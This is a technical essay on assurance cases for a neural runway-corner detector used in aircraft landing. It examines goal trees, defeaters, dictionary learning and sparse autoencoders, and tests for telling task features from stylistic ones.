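According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is not complete until engineers have answered each potential defeater with more evidence or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

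### The goal tree

The tree below splits the two claims into goals that evidence could support directly. The top goal is a robustness requirement from Stage 5 of AMLAS.

```
G0  Corner error stays within its limit on approaches
    that differ from the training images
 |
 +-- Test results and, where possible, formal verification
 |
 +-- G1  The model finds the corners mainly from task features
      |
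      +-- G2  SEPARATION: the model represents contentful and
      |       stylistic features distinctly
      |    |
      |    +-- G2.1  The features found are really the model's
      |    +-- G2.2  Each feature has the correct label
      |    +-- G2.3  The labels could have come out otherwise
      |
      +-- G3  RELIANCE: the output depends mostly on
              contentful features
           |
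           +-- G3.1  The measure of reliance tracks cause
           +-- G3.2  The threshold for "mostly" has a justification
           +-- G3.3  The result holds across operating conditions,
                     rare cases and retrained versions
```

The step from G1 to G0 needs its own support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call this support a side claim, meaning a statement of why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Here the side claim would be that task features look much the same on new approaches, so a model that depends on them will stay accurate. This is plausible for the straight edges of a runway, but less so for painted markings, which wear away.

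### Evidence for separation

G2.1 is necessary because dictionary learning returns a set of atoms for any collection of vectors, even random ones. The developers should show that the atoms can reconstruct embeddings that were not used to find them. They should also replace the original embeddings with the reconstructions and check that the corners hardly move. One defeater is that a reconstruction can be close overall but still lose information that the output step uses. That step responds to only four directions in a 384-dimensional space, so an error along one of them could move a corner while barely affecting the overall fit.

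For G2.2, reviewers who have not seen the labels could look at the image patches that activate each atom and judge what it responds to. The developers could also edit images, for example by erasing the threshold markings without changing the colours, and check that the right atoms respond. Valentin and colleagues label atoms automatically by comparing how often each one is active in the four image sources. They identify a defeater for this method, which is that an atom will wrongly count as contentful if it responds to an incidental property that all four sources share, such as clear skies.

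Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a card with six headings. They derived its contents from a review of 46 papers, and one of their reasons is that later reviewers otherwise lose the reasoning behind a doubt. A card for the clear-sky problem might read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Atoms that respond to clear sky may have the contentful label |
| Who | The developers of the model, in their own list of limitations |
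| When | After labelling, before any application for certification |
| Where | Goal G2.2, for every model with labels based on these four image sources |
| Why | The model could depend on clear skies and still appear to rely on task features |
| How | Add images with cloud and haze, then label the atoms again. Remaining risk: the sources may share other properties. Review if the camera or the image sources change |

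G2.3 is about whether the test could have failed. Valentin and colleagues rank the atoms by how much their activity varies between image sources, then split them at the median into contentful and stylistic. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it labels half the atoms contentful in any model, including one with random weights. The main defeater for G2.3 is therefore that the existence of two groups is no evidence of separation.

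A control experiment could supply better evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for doubts by building a counter-case, an argument against the claim. Here, the developers could deliberately train a bad runway model, for instance by shifting all the labels from one image source ten pixels to the left, so that the model has to recognise the source to score well. If the same analysis gave similar results for this model and the original, it could not distinguish a sound model from a bad one.

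### Evidence for reliance

The best evidence for G3.1 comes from ablation, which means removing a feature from the model's computation and measuring how the output changes. A measure based only on the size of a feature's contribution has an obvious defeater. An atom that adds the same amount to every patch's score could rank among the largest contributors, yet it would have no effect on the corners because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

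G3.2 concerns the word "mostly". Valentin and colleagues do not set a minimum share, and it would be hard to choose one without knowing what a given share means in pixels. In the earlier soft-argmax example, the estimate was 121.2 pixels. If a stylistic feature diverted just 2% of the weight to a patch centred on pixel 7, the estimate would move by about 2.3 pixels:

$$0.02 \times (121.2 - 7) \approx 2.3$$

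That is more than the two-pixel limit, even though 98% of the weight is still in the right place. This is a defeater for any high threshold that isn't based on the permitted error. The developers could derive a better one by varying the stylistic features over the range they expect in service and measuring the largest shift in the corners. The requirement might then be that no realistic change of style moves a corner by more than half a pixel.

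G3.3 is necessary because an average can hide exceptions. A model could rely on style for 10% of its output in 99 images out of 100, and for all of its output in the remaining one. Its average would be 10.9%, close to that of a model that relies on style for 10% in every image. The developers would therefore need separate results for different distances, lighting conditions, runway surfaces and airport layouts, and for the images with the largest errors.

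They would also need new results after retraining, because a retrained network may have different atoms and the old labels may not apply to them. Valentin and colleagues report how much their overall results vary between random seeds, but they leave a full stability analysis to future work. One defeater for this part of G3.3 is that the overall share could stay the same while the features that contribute to it change.

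### A model that uses runway edges and picks the wrong runway

Valentin and colleagues present the two claims as necessary conditions and do not say that a model which meets them is safe. They are right not to, because a model can use only contentful features and still locate the wrong runway. Suppose an airport has parallel runways and the pilot has chosen the left one. A model that relies entirely on runway edges and threshold markings could return the corners of the right one. If the runways are 400 m apart and the aircraft is 3 km away, each near corner would be off by about 118 pixels in the original image.

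The geometry might not expose the mistake. If the two runways have the same dimensions and start level with each other, the four wrong corners are consistent with each other. The pose calculation would then find a good solution that places the aircraft about 400 m to the side of its true position.

In the runway study, the model determines which runway to use from a small coloured square in the corner of the image. Valentin and colleagues excluded that patch from the dictionary and from the analysis of individual patches so that no atom would encode the square. This makes sense for a study of runway features, but their evidence does not cover the choice of runway. The square also does not fit easily into either category, because it looks the same in all four image sources, as a contentful feature should, but is not part of the scene.

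A complete case would need another goal, that the model locates the runway the pilot has selected. Engineers could test this without examining the internals by changing the square from red to blue and checking that all four corners move from the left runway to the right one.

Meeting the claims does not guarantee accuracy either. The pretrained model and the one trained from scratch score almost the same on the study's measure of reliance, but the one trained from scratch is much less accurate on the test images. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot explain this difference.

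A necessary condition can still provide useful evidence if enough bad models fail it. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidate models depend on shortcuts, and every sound model passes the check. If five of the ten bad models fail, 95 models pass, and about 5% of those are bad. If only one bad model fails, 99 pass, and about 9% of those are bad, which is hardly better than the original 10%. Developers can use the control experiment for G2.3 to find out which situation they are in.

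### When appearance should affect the answer

It is less clear that the claims are strictly necessary. Valentin and colleagues count haze as style, but haze affects what a camera can see of a runway, and a good estimate might have to account for it.

An aircraft is 3 km from the start of a 3 km runway, at a height of 157 m. With the focal length used earlier, the far end of the runway appears 23.2 pixels below the horizon. If haze hides the last 500 m, the furthest visible part is 5.5 km away and appears 25.3 pixels below the horizon. A model that mistakes the last visible tarmac for the end of the runway will place the far corners about two pixels too low, which uses up the whole error budget. A model that recognises haze could learn to correct for this, and it would then be more accurate because its output depended more on a stylistic feature.

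Correcting for haze differs from the earlier example of a model that recognises an image source and shifts its answer to match faulty labels. Haze hides distant objects at every airport, so a correction for it can carry over to new approaches, whereas the link between a simulator's colours and a one-pixel shift is an accident of the dataset. A cue is dangerous when its connection to the answer may break in service, and for some appearance cues that connection lasts.

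It is better to keep Valentin and colleagues' definition of "contentful" and treat haze as an exception than to reclassify haze as contentful. If "contentful" meant "anything that helps", the reliance claim would be nearly empty, because every accurate model relies on features that help. Valentin and colleagues avoid this circularity by labelling atoms without reference to the model's error. The word "mostly" in the claim already allows some reliance on style, though in an image with thick haze, legitimate reliance on style could be a large share of the total.

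A safe model might also fail the separation claim. It could have one feature for runway edges in bright sunlight and another for runway edges under cloud, each mixing content with style, and still find the corners reliably in both conditions. So the claims are necessary for one way of demonstrating safety, but not for safety itself, and AMLAS lets developers choose other ways to demonstrate it. This fits the original wording, which is about whether a model is assurable.

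For an assurance case, this suggests a slightly different reliance claim, namely that the output depends mostly on contentful features and that the developers have identified and justified every stylistic feature that can move a corner significantly. For haze, the justification would include a physical explanation and tests on hazy approaches.

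## How are internal features found, and can the decomposition be trusted?

Checking the separation claim requires inspecting internal features, but a patch embedding in the runway model is a list of 384 numbers. In large transformers, a single number (the output of one "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things, so there may not be one number for blue sky and another for cloud.

There are two reasons to expect that features won't each line up with a single number in the embedding. First, the output step uses an embedding only through its products with four learned vectors. Rotating all the embeddings and the four vectors together would change the individual numbers but not the corners, so the output step does not favor features that line up with single numbers. Second, the network may need more features than it has numbers. A 384-dimensional space has room for at most 384 mutually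 perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and a small overlap does little harm if few features are present in any one patch. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. To represent blue sky, the network adds some amount of the "blue sky" direction to the embedding:

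$$z_p = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_m d_m$$

Each *d* is a direction and each *x* is an amount. Valentin and colleagues use a version of the hypothesis in which most amounts are zero for any one patch. A patch at the runway threshold might combine "white stripe", "dark tarmac" and "Bing Maps colours", and little else.

This assumption may be only partly true. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention research suggesting that some features do not correspond to single directions. The angle of a runway edge could be one such feature, because it varies continuously. A method that looks for single directions might then split it into several features, each covering a range of angles.

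### Dictionary learning and K-SVD

Dictionary learning looks for directions (atoms) and amounts that fit a large set of embeddings at the same time:

$$\min_{D,X} \lVert Z - DX \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_i \rVert_0 \le k, \quad \lVert d_j \rVert_2 = 1$$

The columns of *Z* are the embeddings, and the columns of *D* are the atoms, each of length one. Column *xᵢ* of *X* gives the amount of each atom used to reconstruct embedding *i*, and at most *k* of these amounts can be nonzero. The goal is to minimise the total squared error of the reconstructions.

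Without the limit *k*, infinitely many dictionaries would fit equally well. A dictionary usually has more atoms than dimensions, which rules out methods such as principal component analysis that can return only one component per dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the atoms candidate estimates of the model's features, because a good fit does not show that the model has those features.

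Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best solution in general. With 512 atoms and eight active, each embedding has about 10¹⁷ possible sets of active atoms. The runway study uses K-SVD, an approximate method from 2006 that alternates between two steps.

The first step keeps the dictionary fixed and chooses atoms for each embedding by matching pursuit. The algorithm finds the atom that has the largest inner product with the embedding, scales the atom by that inner product, and subtracts the result from the embedding. It repeats this on the remainder, called the residual, until it has used *k* atoms.

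Suppose we decompose the embedding (4, 3) into at most two atoms from a dictionary of three: *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Round | Residual at the start | Match with *a* | Match with *b* | Match with *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.8 of *c* |
| 2 | (1.12, −0.84) | 1.12 | −0.84 | 0 | 1.12 of *a* |
| End | (0, −0.84) | | | | |

The reconstruction is (4, 3.84), so the second number is wrong by 0.84. Matching pursuit missed an exact answer, 4*a* + 3*b*, because it chose *c* first and did not revise that choice. A second exact answer is 1.75*a* + 3.75*c*, so even a perfect algorithm could not determine from this embedding alone which pair of features the network had combined.

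The second step keeps fixed which atoms each embedding uses and improves the atoms one at a time. For atom *c*, the algorithm takes the embeddings that use *c*, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces *c* with the single direction that best fits what remains. If each embedding may use only one atom, the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 3) are both assigned to *c*, with a total squared error of 2.32. The update turns *c* to about (0.76, 0.65), a direction between the two embeddings, and reduces the error to 0.21.

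There is a condition that guarantees a unique sparse description. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, give it in terms of the dictionary's coherence μ, which is the largest inner product between any two different atoms, ignoring sign:

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

In the example, *b* and *c* have an inner product of 0.8, so the guarantee covers only one active atom. For eight active atoms, μ must be below 1/15, so every pair of atoms must be within about four degrees of perpendicular. A set of 512 atoms in 384 dimensions could in principle meet this requirement, but when *DB-KSVD* applied the method to a language model, some atoms were almost identical.

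A description can fail the condition and still be correct, but near-duplicate atoms could mislead the engineers who label them. If the algorithm used one copy of a "runway edge" atom mainly for X-Plane images and the other mainly for satellite images, a single task feature would look like two stylistic features.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, instead of K-SVD. The encoder multiplies the embedding by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero, which gives all the amounts in one step. The decoder multiplies the amounts by the dictionary to rebuild the embedding. Gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder together.

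The encoder is fast because it selects atoms with one matrix multiplication, but a search may find better ones. K-SVD runs a separate search for each embedding, which used to make it too slow for large datasets. *DB-KSVD*, the version used in the runway study, processes 2.6 million language-model embeddings in about eight minutes, while the original algorithm would take an estimated 30 days or more.

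The two methods give similar results. On whole-image embeddings from DINOv2-B, a larger version of the runway model's network, K-SVD explained 81.7% of the variance and a sparse autoencoder 79.4%. The autoencoder did better when a classifier could use only one atom, scoring 0.932 against K-SVD's 0.893. K-SVD's lead in reconstruction was larger on DINOv2-S, the network in the runway model.

Nearly all the evidence about whether to trust dictionaries comes from sparse autoencoders, and most of it comes from language models. K-SVD minimises the same kind of error under a similar sparsity limit, so the same concerns apply to it, but the percentages reported for sparse autoencoders may not.

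### The runway dictionary

Valentin and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 512 atoms to the runway model's embeddings, with eight atoms active per embedding. From each of the 47,472 test images, they took the embeddings of the four patches with the most weight in the output step, plus one vector that the network computes for the whole image, for a total of about 237,000 vectors. The dictionary explained over 90% of the variance on a held-out batch from the same pool.

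They selected patches because background patches greatly outnumber those on the runway and would otherwise have dominated the dictionary. But the four selected patches are only 1.6% of the 256 in an image. The team then used the dictionary to describe all 12.15 million patches, and the 90% figure does not cover the other 98.4%. Those patches matter because accurate corners require almost no weight on the background, so the analysis has to explain why background patches get low scores. They also matter because the study labels each atom by how often it is active across all patches, including those the dictionary may describe badly.

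Even in the selected pool, up to 10% of the variance is unexplained. If *e* is the part of an embedding that the atoms miss, the patch's score for corner *k* has two parts:

$$w_k^{\top} z_p = w_k^{\top} D x_p + w_k^{\top} e_p$$

The defeater for G2.1 arises because the output step uses both parts. If *e* were spread evenly over all directions, only about 1% of it would lie in the four that affect the output step, but K-SVD does not prevent more of it from lying there.

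In the earlier soft-argmax example, three patches had scores of 0, 2 and 1, and the estimate was 121.2 pixels. Suppose the third patch's score came entirely from *e*. Without it, the scores would be 0, 2 and 0, and the estimate would fall by 2.2 pixels to 119.0. A stylistic feature could therefore affect the corners without appearing as an atom, and an analysis that only added up the contributions of atoms would miss it.

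### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

A high share of explained variance does not show that the atoms are the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared often and others rarely, as features seem to in real networks. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs, giving each the correct total number of atoms and the correct number of active ones.

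All four methods explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions the four methods found were common ones.

The runway dictionary has some advantages over these. TopK allows a fixed number of active atoms for each input, as K-SVD does, and it recovered nearly every direction in an easier test where all directions were equally common. The runway study also uses only 1.3 atoms per dimension, compared with 32 in the experiment. But nobody knows how many features the runway network has. The bias toward common features is a particular safety concern because a dictionary could represent ordinary approaches well and still have no atom for worn paint or an unusual runway surface.

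### Agreement between runs

If the atoms belong to the network, a second run of the algorithm with a different random seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this on language models by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if both the atoms and their encoder vectors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

Training runs shared only 30% of their atoms for a dictionary of 131,000 atoms trained on part of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one of about 33,000 atoms on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms appeared in only one run. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single run probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the embedding space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

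Dictionaries learned from vision models also vary between training runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 several times and found an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched atoms from different runs. To make dictionaries more stable, they proposed requiring each atom to be, or be close to, a weighted average of real embeddings.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, showed that most of the improvement in agreement between runs came from starting all the runs with the new constraint from the same dictionary, so that they agreed before training began. On DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit pictures, the average distance between matched atoms was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.243 for the constrained ones. When ordinary autoencoders also shared a starting dictionary, the distance fell to 0.068.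 They also point out that embeddings often share a large common component, which makes all atoms look alike. In the DINOv2 data, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.298 before they subtracted this component and about zero afterwards.

Others think the low agreement is less serious than it looks, because the atoms that matter most do reappear across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, an atom had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable atoms damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms also covered much the same region of the embedding space in each run, though the autoencoders divided it differently. *Interpreting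 the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports near-perfect agreement across five runs for the atoms that carry the most energy.

This reply supports claims about the model's average behaviour more than claims about its behaviour in rare conditions. An atom that is active in one image out of 10,000 has almost no effect on an average, but it could determine where the model places the corners in that image.

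Two atoms can also point the same way and still respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the atoms do. Li removed an atom from a vision model's computation, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first one. Each setting had five dictionaries and 2,560 pairs:

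| Model and layer | Atoms | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 70% |

In a preliminary test on layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary to 6,144 atoms substantially increased the share of pairs that passed, to 41%. The runway study uses the last layer of a smaller DINOv2 and 512 atoms, which suggests that its agreement could be higher still. This is a guess until someone measures it, because K-SVD is a different algorithm and Valentin and colleagues retrained the network on runways.

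### Untrained networks and random atoms

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its atoms have recognisable meanings. For language models, they have one model describe an atom from examples that activate it, and a second model use the description to predict which other examples will activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, so that the networks had learned nothing, and trained autoencoders on their activations. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the atoms scored about as well as those from the trained networks.

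One explanation is that a random network passes on the structure of its input. If a word always enters as the same vector, its output vector is also consistent, and an atom can respond to it. But atoms from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while atoms from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

The same could easily happen with images. An untrained vision transformer still receives the pixels of each patch, so some of its atoms might respond to white stripes on a dark surface. The patches that activate such an atom would look like threshold markings, even though the network had never learned to find a runway. The runway study does not include an untrained network as a control, since even its model trained "from scratch" had learned from runway images.

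Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the atoms were fixed random directions. In another, they started as random directions and could move only until their similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8. These baselines scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on three tests: 0.87 against the ordinary autoencoders' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising a concept from a few atoms, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

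These results are weaker evidence against dictionaries than they first appear. A similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. When the atoms were completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Still, the common tests do not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones very well. This also makes the similar scores of K-SVD and sparse autoencoders harder to interpret. *DB-KSVD* suggests that both methods may be close to the best possible result, but the tests may just be too easy.

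Other tests discriminate better. In Li's experiment, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when the second dictionary had random atoms. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that each atom at a layer's output depends strongly on fewer input atoms in trained networks than in random ones. Both tests examine what the network does with the atoms rather than which patches activate them.

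### Comparison with simpler methods

If atoms capture the network's features well, they should also be useful for practical tasks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of language and found that how useful atoms appear depends heavily on what they are compared with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), for example, classifiers built on atoms seemed to have an advantage, but this shrank once the comparison included a stronger classifier built on the original embeddings.

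A simple method can also outperform autoencoder atoms by a wide margin. One benchmark measured how well researchers could make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between embeddings of two languages scored 84.5, while the same method with autoencoder atoms scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the atoms may not account for the whole gap. Results for vision are more encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports competitive performance on images that differ from the training data.

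Engineers who want to know whether an embedding reveals its image source should train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples, because this provides a check that does not depend on the dictionary. A dictionary is useful for finding features that nobody thought to label, and an assurance case does not need its atoms to be the best classifier. The case does have to establish that the network itself uses the atoms, which success on a practical task would not show.

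### Checks that an assessor could require

The runway study reports one figure about the quality of its dictionary, the variance explained in the selected pool. An assessor could ask for four further results:

| Check | Procedure | Result that would count against the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction by operating condition | Report explained variance separately for background patches and for each distance, light level, runway surface and image source | A condition with much lower explained variance than the average |
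| Replacement | Replace every embedding with its reconstruction and measure how far each corner moves | Movements that are large compared with the two-pixel limit |
| Stability across seeds | Fit the dictionary several times from different starting points, match the atoms and compare the effects of removing them | Important atoms without a match, or conclusions that change between runs |
| Untrained-network control | Repeat the whole analysis on the same network with random weights | Similar scores and equally convincing pictures |

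As with reliance, an average can hide exceptions. An average of 90% could combine 92% for common patches with 52% for a rare type that makes up one patch in 20. The dictionary should also be tested on airports that were not used to fit it.

The replacement check should report its result in pixels. Studies of language models often report the share of the model's performance that survives, where replacing the embeddings with zeros counts as losing all of it. In the runway model, zeros would put every corner at the centre of the crop. If that gave an average error of 50 pixels, a reconstruction that raised the error from 4.4 to 6.7 pixels would still preserve 95% of the performance, even though the extra 2.3 pixels exceed the whole error budget. The check should also record how far the predicted corners move in each image, since the average error can stay the same while some corners improve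 and others get worse.

For the seed check, developers should separate two sources of variation. Refitting the dictionary to the same network shows how much the atoms depend on the algorithm, while retraining the network shows how much the network itself varies. Variation from refitting matters even if the manufacturer freezes the weights. Given the results above, perfect agreement between atoms may be an unrealistic requirement. A more realistic one is that the conclusion stays the same, for example that task features account for a similar share of the output in every refitted dictionary.

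The replacement check should come first because it needs no labels or new training, and Valentin and colleagues have already computed the sparse description of every patch in the test set. If the corners barely move, the remainder *e* is unimportant on those images. If they move by several pixels, the atoms leave out something the output depends on, and the developers would have to improve the dictionary before labelling any of its atoms.

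## How can a feature be shown to belong to the task and not to the style?

Dictionary learning returns atoms without labels, so the developers must work out which of the 512 atoms are contentful. Valentin and colleagues do this by comparing how often each atom is active in images from the four sources. An atom active about equally often in every source probably responds to something the sources share, such as the shape of a runway. An atom active almost only in X-Plane images probably responds to the look of X-Plane.

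### Activation rates in four image sources

The test starts from an atom's activation rate in each source. This is the share of the source's patches in which the atom has a nonzero amount, leaving out the patch with the coloured square. The coefficient of variation then measures how much the rate differs between sources:

$$p_j^s = \frac{\text{patches from source } s \text{ with } x_{jp} \neq 0}{\text{all patches from source } s}, \qquad CV_j = \frac{\mathrm{std}_s(p_j^s)}{\mathrm{mean}_s(p_j^s)}$$

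Dividing by the mean puts common and rare atoms on the same scale. Suppose that atom A responds to threshold markings and atom B to the grass texture in X-Plane:

| Atom | X-Plane | Google Earth Studio | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.081 | 1.35 |

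With four sources, the coefficient cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73. An atom reaches this value if its rate is *r* in one source and zero in the others, because the mean is then *r*/4 and the standard deviation is √3·*r*/4. An atom that is equally active in two sources and absent from the other two has a coefficient of 1. If it is equally active in three and absent from one, the coefficient is 0.58.

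The rate does not measure how strongly an atom is active. An atom could be active on 10% of patches in every source, but three times as strongly in X-Plane as in the other sources. Its coefficient would be zero, even though it adds three times as much to the embeddings of X-Plane images. Developers should therefore compare average activations as well as rates.

### The split at the median

Valentin and colleagues rank the atoms by this coefficient and call the lower half contentful and the upper half stylistic. (One sentence in the paper describes the split in terms of the activation rate, but this is a slip. Taken literally, it would make the rare atoms contentful.)

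The median cut would give 256 contentful and 256 stylistic atoms for a model whose coefficients all lie between 0.02 and 0.10, even though hardly any of its atoms are tied to a source. It would give the same split for a model whose coefficients all lie between 0.9 and 1.7, where nearly all the atoms are tied to a source. The split alone therefore cannot refute the separation claim.

The distribution of the atoms' coefficients could show whether a model separates content from style. If it does, many atoms should have coefficients near zero, many others should have much higher ones, and few should fall in between. A single broad hump would mean that the cutoff divides atoms with similar coefficients. Valentin and colleagues plot the distribution and mark the median, but they do not report a test for two peaks.

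To measure how much the coefficients vary by chance, the developers would shuffle the source labels at random, recalculate every coefficient, and repeat this many times. If 99% of the shuffled coefficients were below 0.15, they could count how many of the real ones were above it. That count could be anything from 0 to 512, so it would provide information about the model. They should shuffle whole images, because patches from the same image are not independent, and compare atoms with similar rates.

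Chance affects rare atoms most. The test set has about three million patches per source, so an atom that is active on one patch in 100,000 is active on about 30 patches in each. Even if these activations were independent, random variation would typically produce a coefficient of about 0.16, more than twice that of atom A. Rare atoms are therefore more likely to be placed in the stylistic half, including any that respond to unusual but real runway features.

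The developers would also need to run the test on a network with random weights. If that network's coefficients had the same distribution as the trained model's, the pattern would come from the images and not from anything the model had learned. The study reports neither control.

### Pictures of the atoms

Valentin and colleagues also check the labels by eye. For four contentful and four stylistic atoms, they show the four patches where each atom is most active, with some of the surrounding image. The patches for the contentful atoms show threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while those for the stylistic atoms show rendering artefacts and background textures.

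These pictures are easy for a certification reviewer to understand, and they show that at least some labels agree with human judgement, but not how many. The eight atoms are less than 2% of the dictionary, and Valentin and colleagues describe the selection as "slightly curated". Even a random selection of this size would be weak evidence. If 30% of the contentful labels were wrong, four random contentful atoms would all look right 24% of the time (0.7⁴). By the rule of three, reviewers would need to inspect about 60 random atoms without finding a mistake to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the labels are wrong.

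The patches that activate an atom most strongly may also be unrepresentative. An atom with a rate of 0.10 is active on about 1.2 million test patches, and the pictures show four of them. It might respond strongly to threshold markings and weakly to any pale object, including roofs and clouds. A better display would include patches drawn at random from the strong, medium and weak activations. Reviewers should also see random patches unrelated to the atom, because many patches near a runway show an edge or a marking anyway.

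### Style that passes as content

The test assumes that the four sources cover the ways appearance can vary. This assumption already fails because all four show only clear skies, and the test could also misclassify other kinds of style as content for less obvious reasons.

One reason is that some sources are more alike than others. Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps all use satellite imagery, so an atom that responds to the grain of satellite photographs could be equally active in those three and absent from X-Plane. Its coefficient would be 0.58, and whether it counts as contentful would depend on the median. Bougacha and colleagues found evidence of these similarities when they trained runway detectors on one source at a time. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images, while the X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane and poorly on everything else.

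A stylistic property can also vary within each source but not between sources. If long shadows were equally common in all four, an atom for them would have equal rates and be classed as contentful, even though Valentin and colleagues give the lighting at a given time of day as an example of style.

The cross-source test can show that a feature belongs to the scene, but not that it belongs to the task, because every source shows the same airports. Anything fixed to the ground appears in all of them, even if it is unrelated to the runway. For example, many airports have a taxiway parallel to the runway, and a model could use it to help place the runway's far corners. An atom for taxiway edges would have a low coefficient, but the model would make errors at an airport where the taxiway stops halfway.

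New images would expose some of these errors. Bougacha and colleagues' dataset has about 26,000 images from a fifth source, Flight Simulator, which the runway study did not use. The first version of the dataset also includes labelled footage from real landings. If an atom is contentful, its rate should be similar in the Flight Simulator images and the real footage, provided the runways and distances are comparable. Flight Simulator and X-Plane can also render clouds and darkness, so developers could test whether a supposed runway atom depends on good weather.

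### Content that passes as style

The opposite error, labeling a task feature as stylistic, occurs when the feature is visible in only some sources. Suppose X-Plane draws the runway edge lights sharply, but the satellite photographs are too coarse to show them. An atom for edge lights would have a coefficient close to √3 and be labeled stylistic, even though the lights mark the edges the model needs to find.

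A different mix of airports can have the same effect. Bougacha and colleagues planned about 30,000 images per source, 30 for each of roughly 980 runways, but quality control left only about 18,000 for Bing Maps. If the discarded images came mostly from certain airports, the sources no longer show the runways in the same proportions.

An atom that responds to pale concrete runways might be active on 10% of patches in three sources but only 2% in Bing Maps, if quality control removed most of the concrete runways there. The coefficient would then be 0.43, six times that of atom A, although the atom responds to the runway surface in the same way in every source. Using only the scenarios that survived quality control in all four sources would remove this problem.

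*DivIL* (2025) describes a related fault, over-invariance, in training methods that reward invariance. With a limited number of environments, these methods can discard minor but genuine invariant features as spurious. In the runway case, this error makes the model look more dependent on style than it is. That is safer than understating the dependence, but it could lead developers to reject a sound model or train away a feature it needs.

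### When can content be identified?

Theoretical work on content and style explains why the test needs several sources. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without assumptions about the model and the data, no method can recover the separate factors behind a set of images from the images alone. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing their distribution.

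A small example shows how this works. Let *c* be the width of a runway and *s* the warmth of the colours, scaled so that both follow the same bell curve with mean zero and are independent. Now define two new factors:

$$c' = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad s' = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*c′* and *s′* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that generates images from *c′* and *s′* can produce exactly the same collection of images as one that uses *c* and *s*, so no one can tell from the collection which pair is the real one. The theorem also covers other distributions, including uniform ones.

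Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. Dictionary learning adds a sparsity assumption, which can favour some directions over others. But sparsity does not show which atoms are style, so the runway study needs the source labels to identify them.

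A stronger kind of extra information is a pair of images with the same content and different style. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, define content as whatever always stays the same within a pair, and style as whatever may change:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

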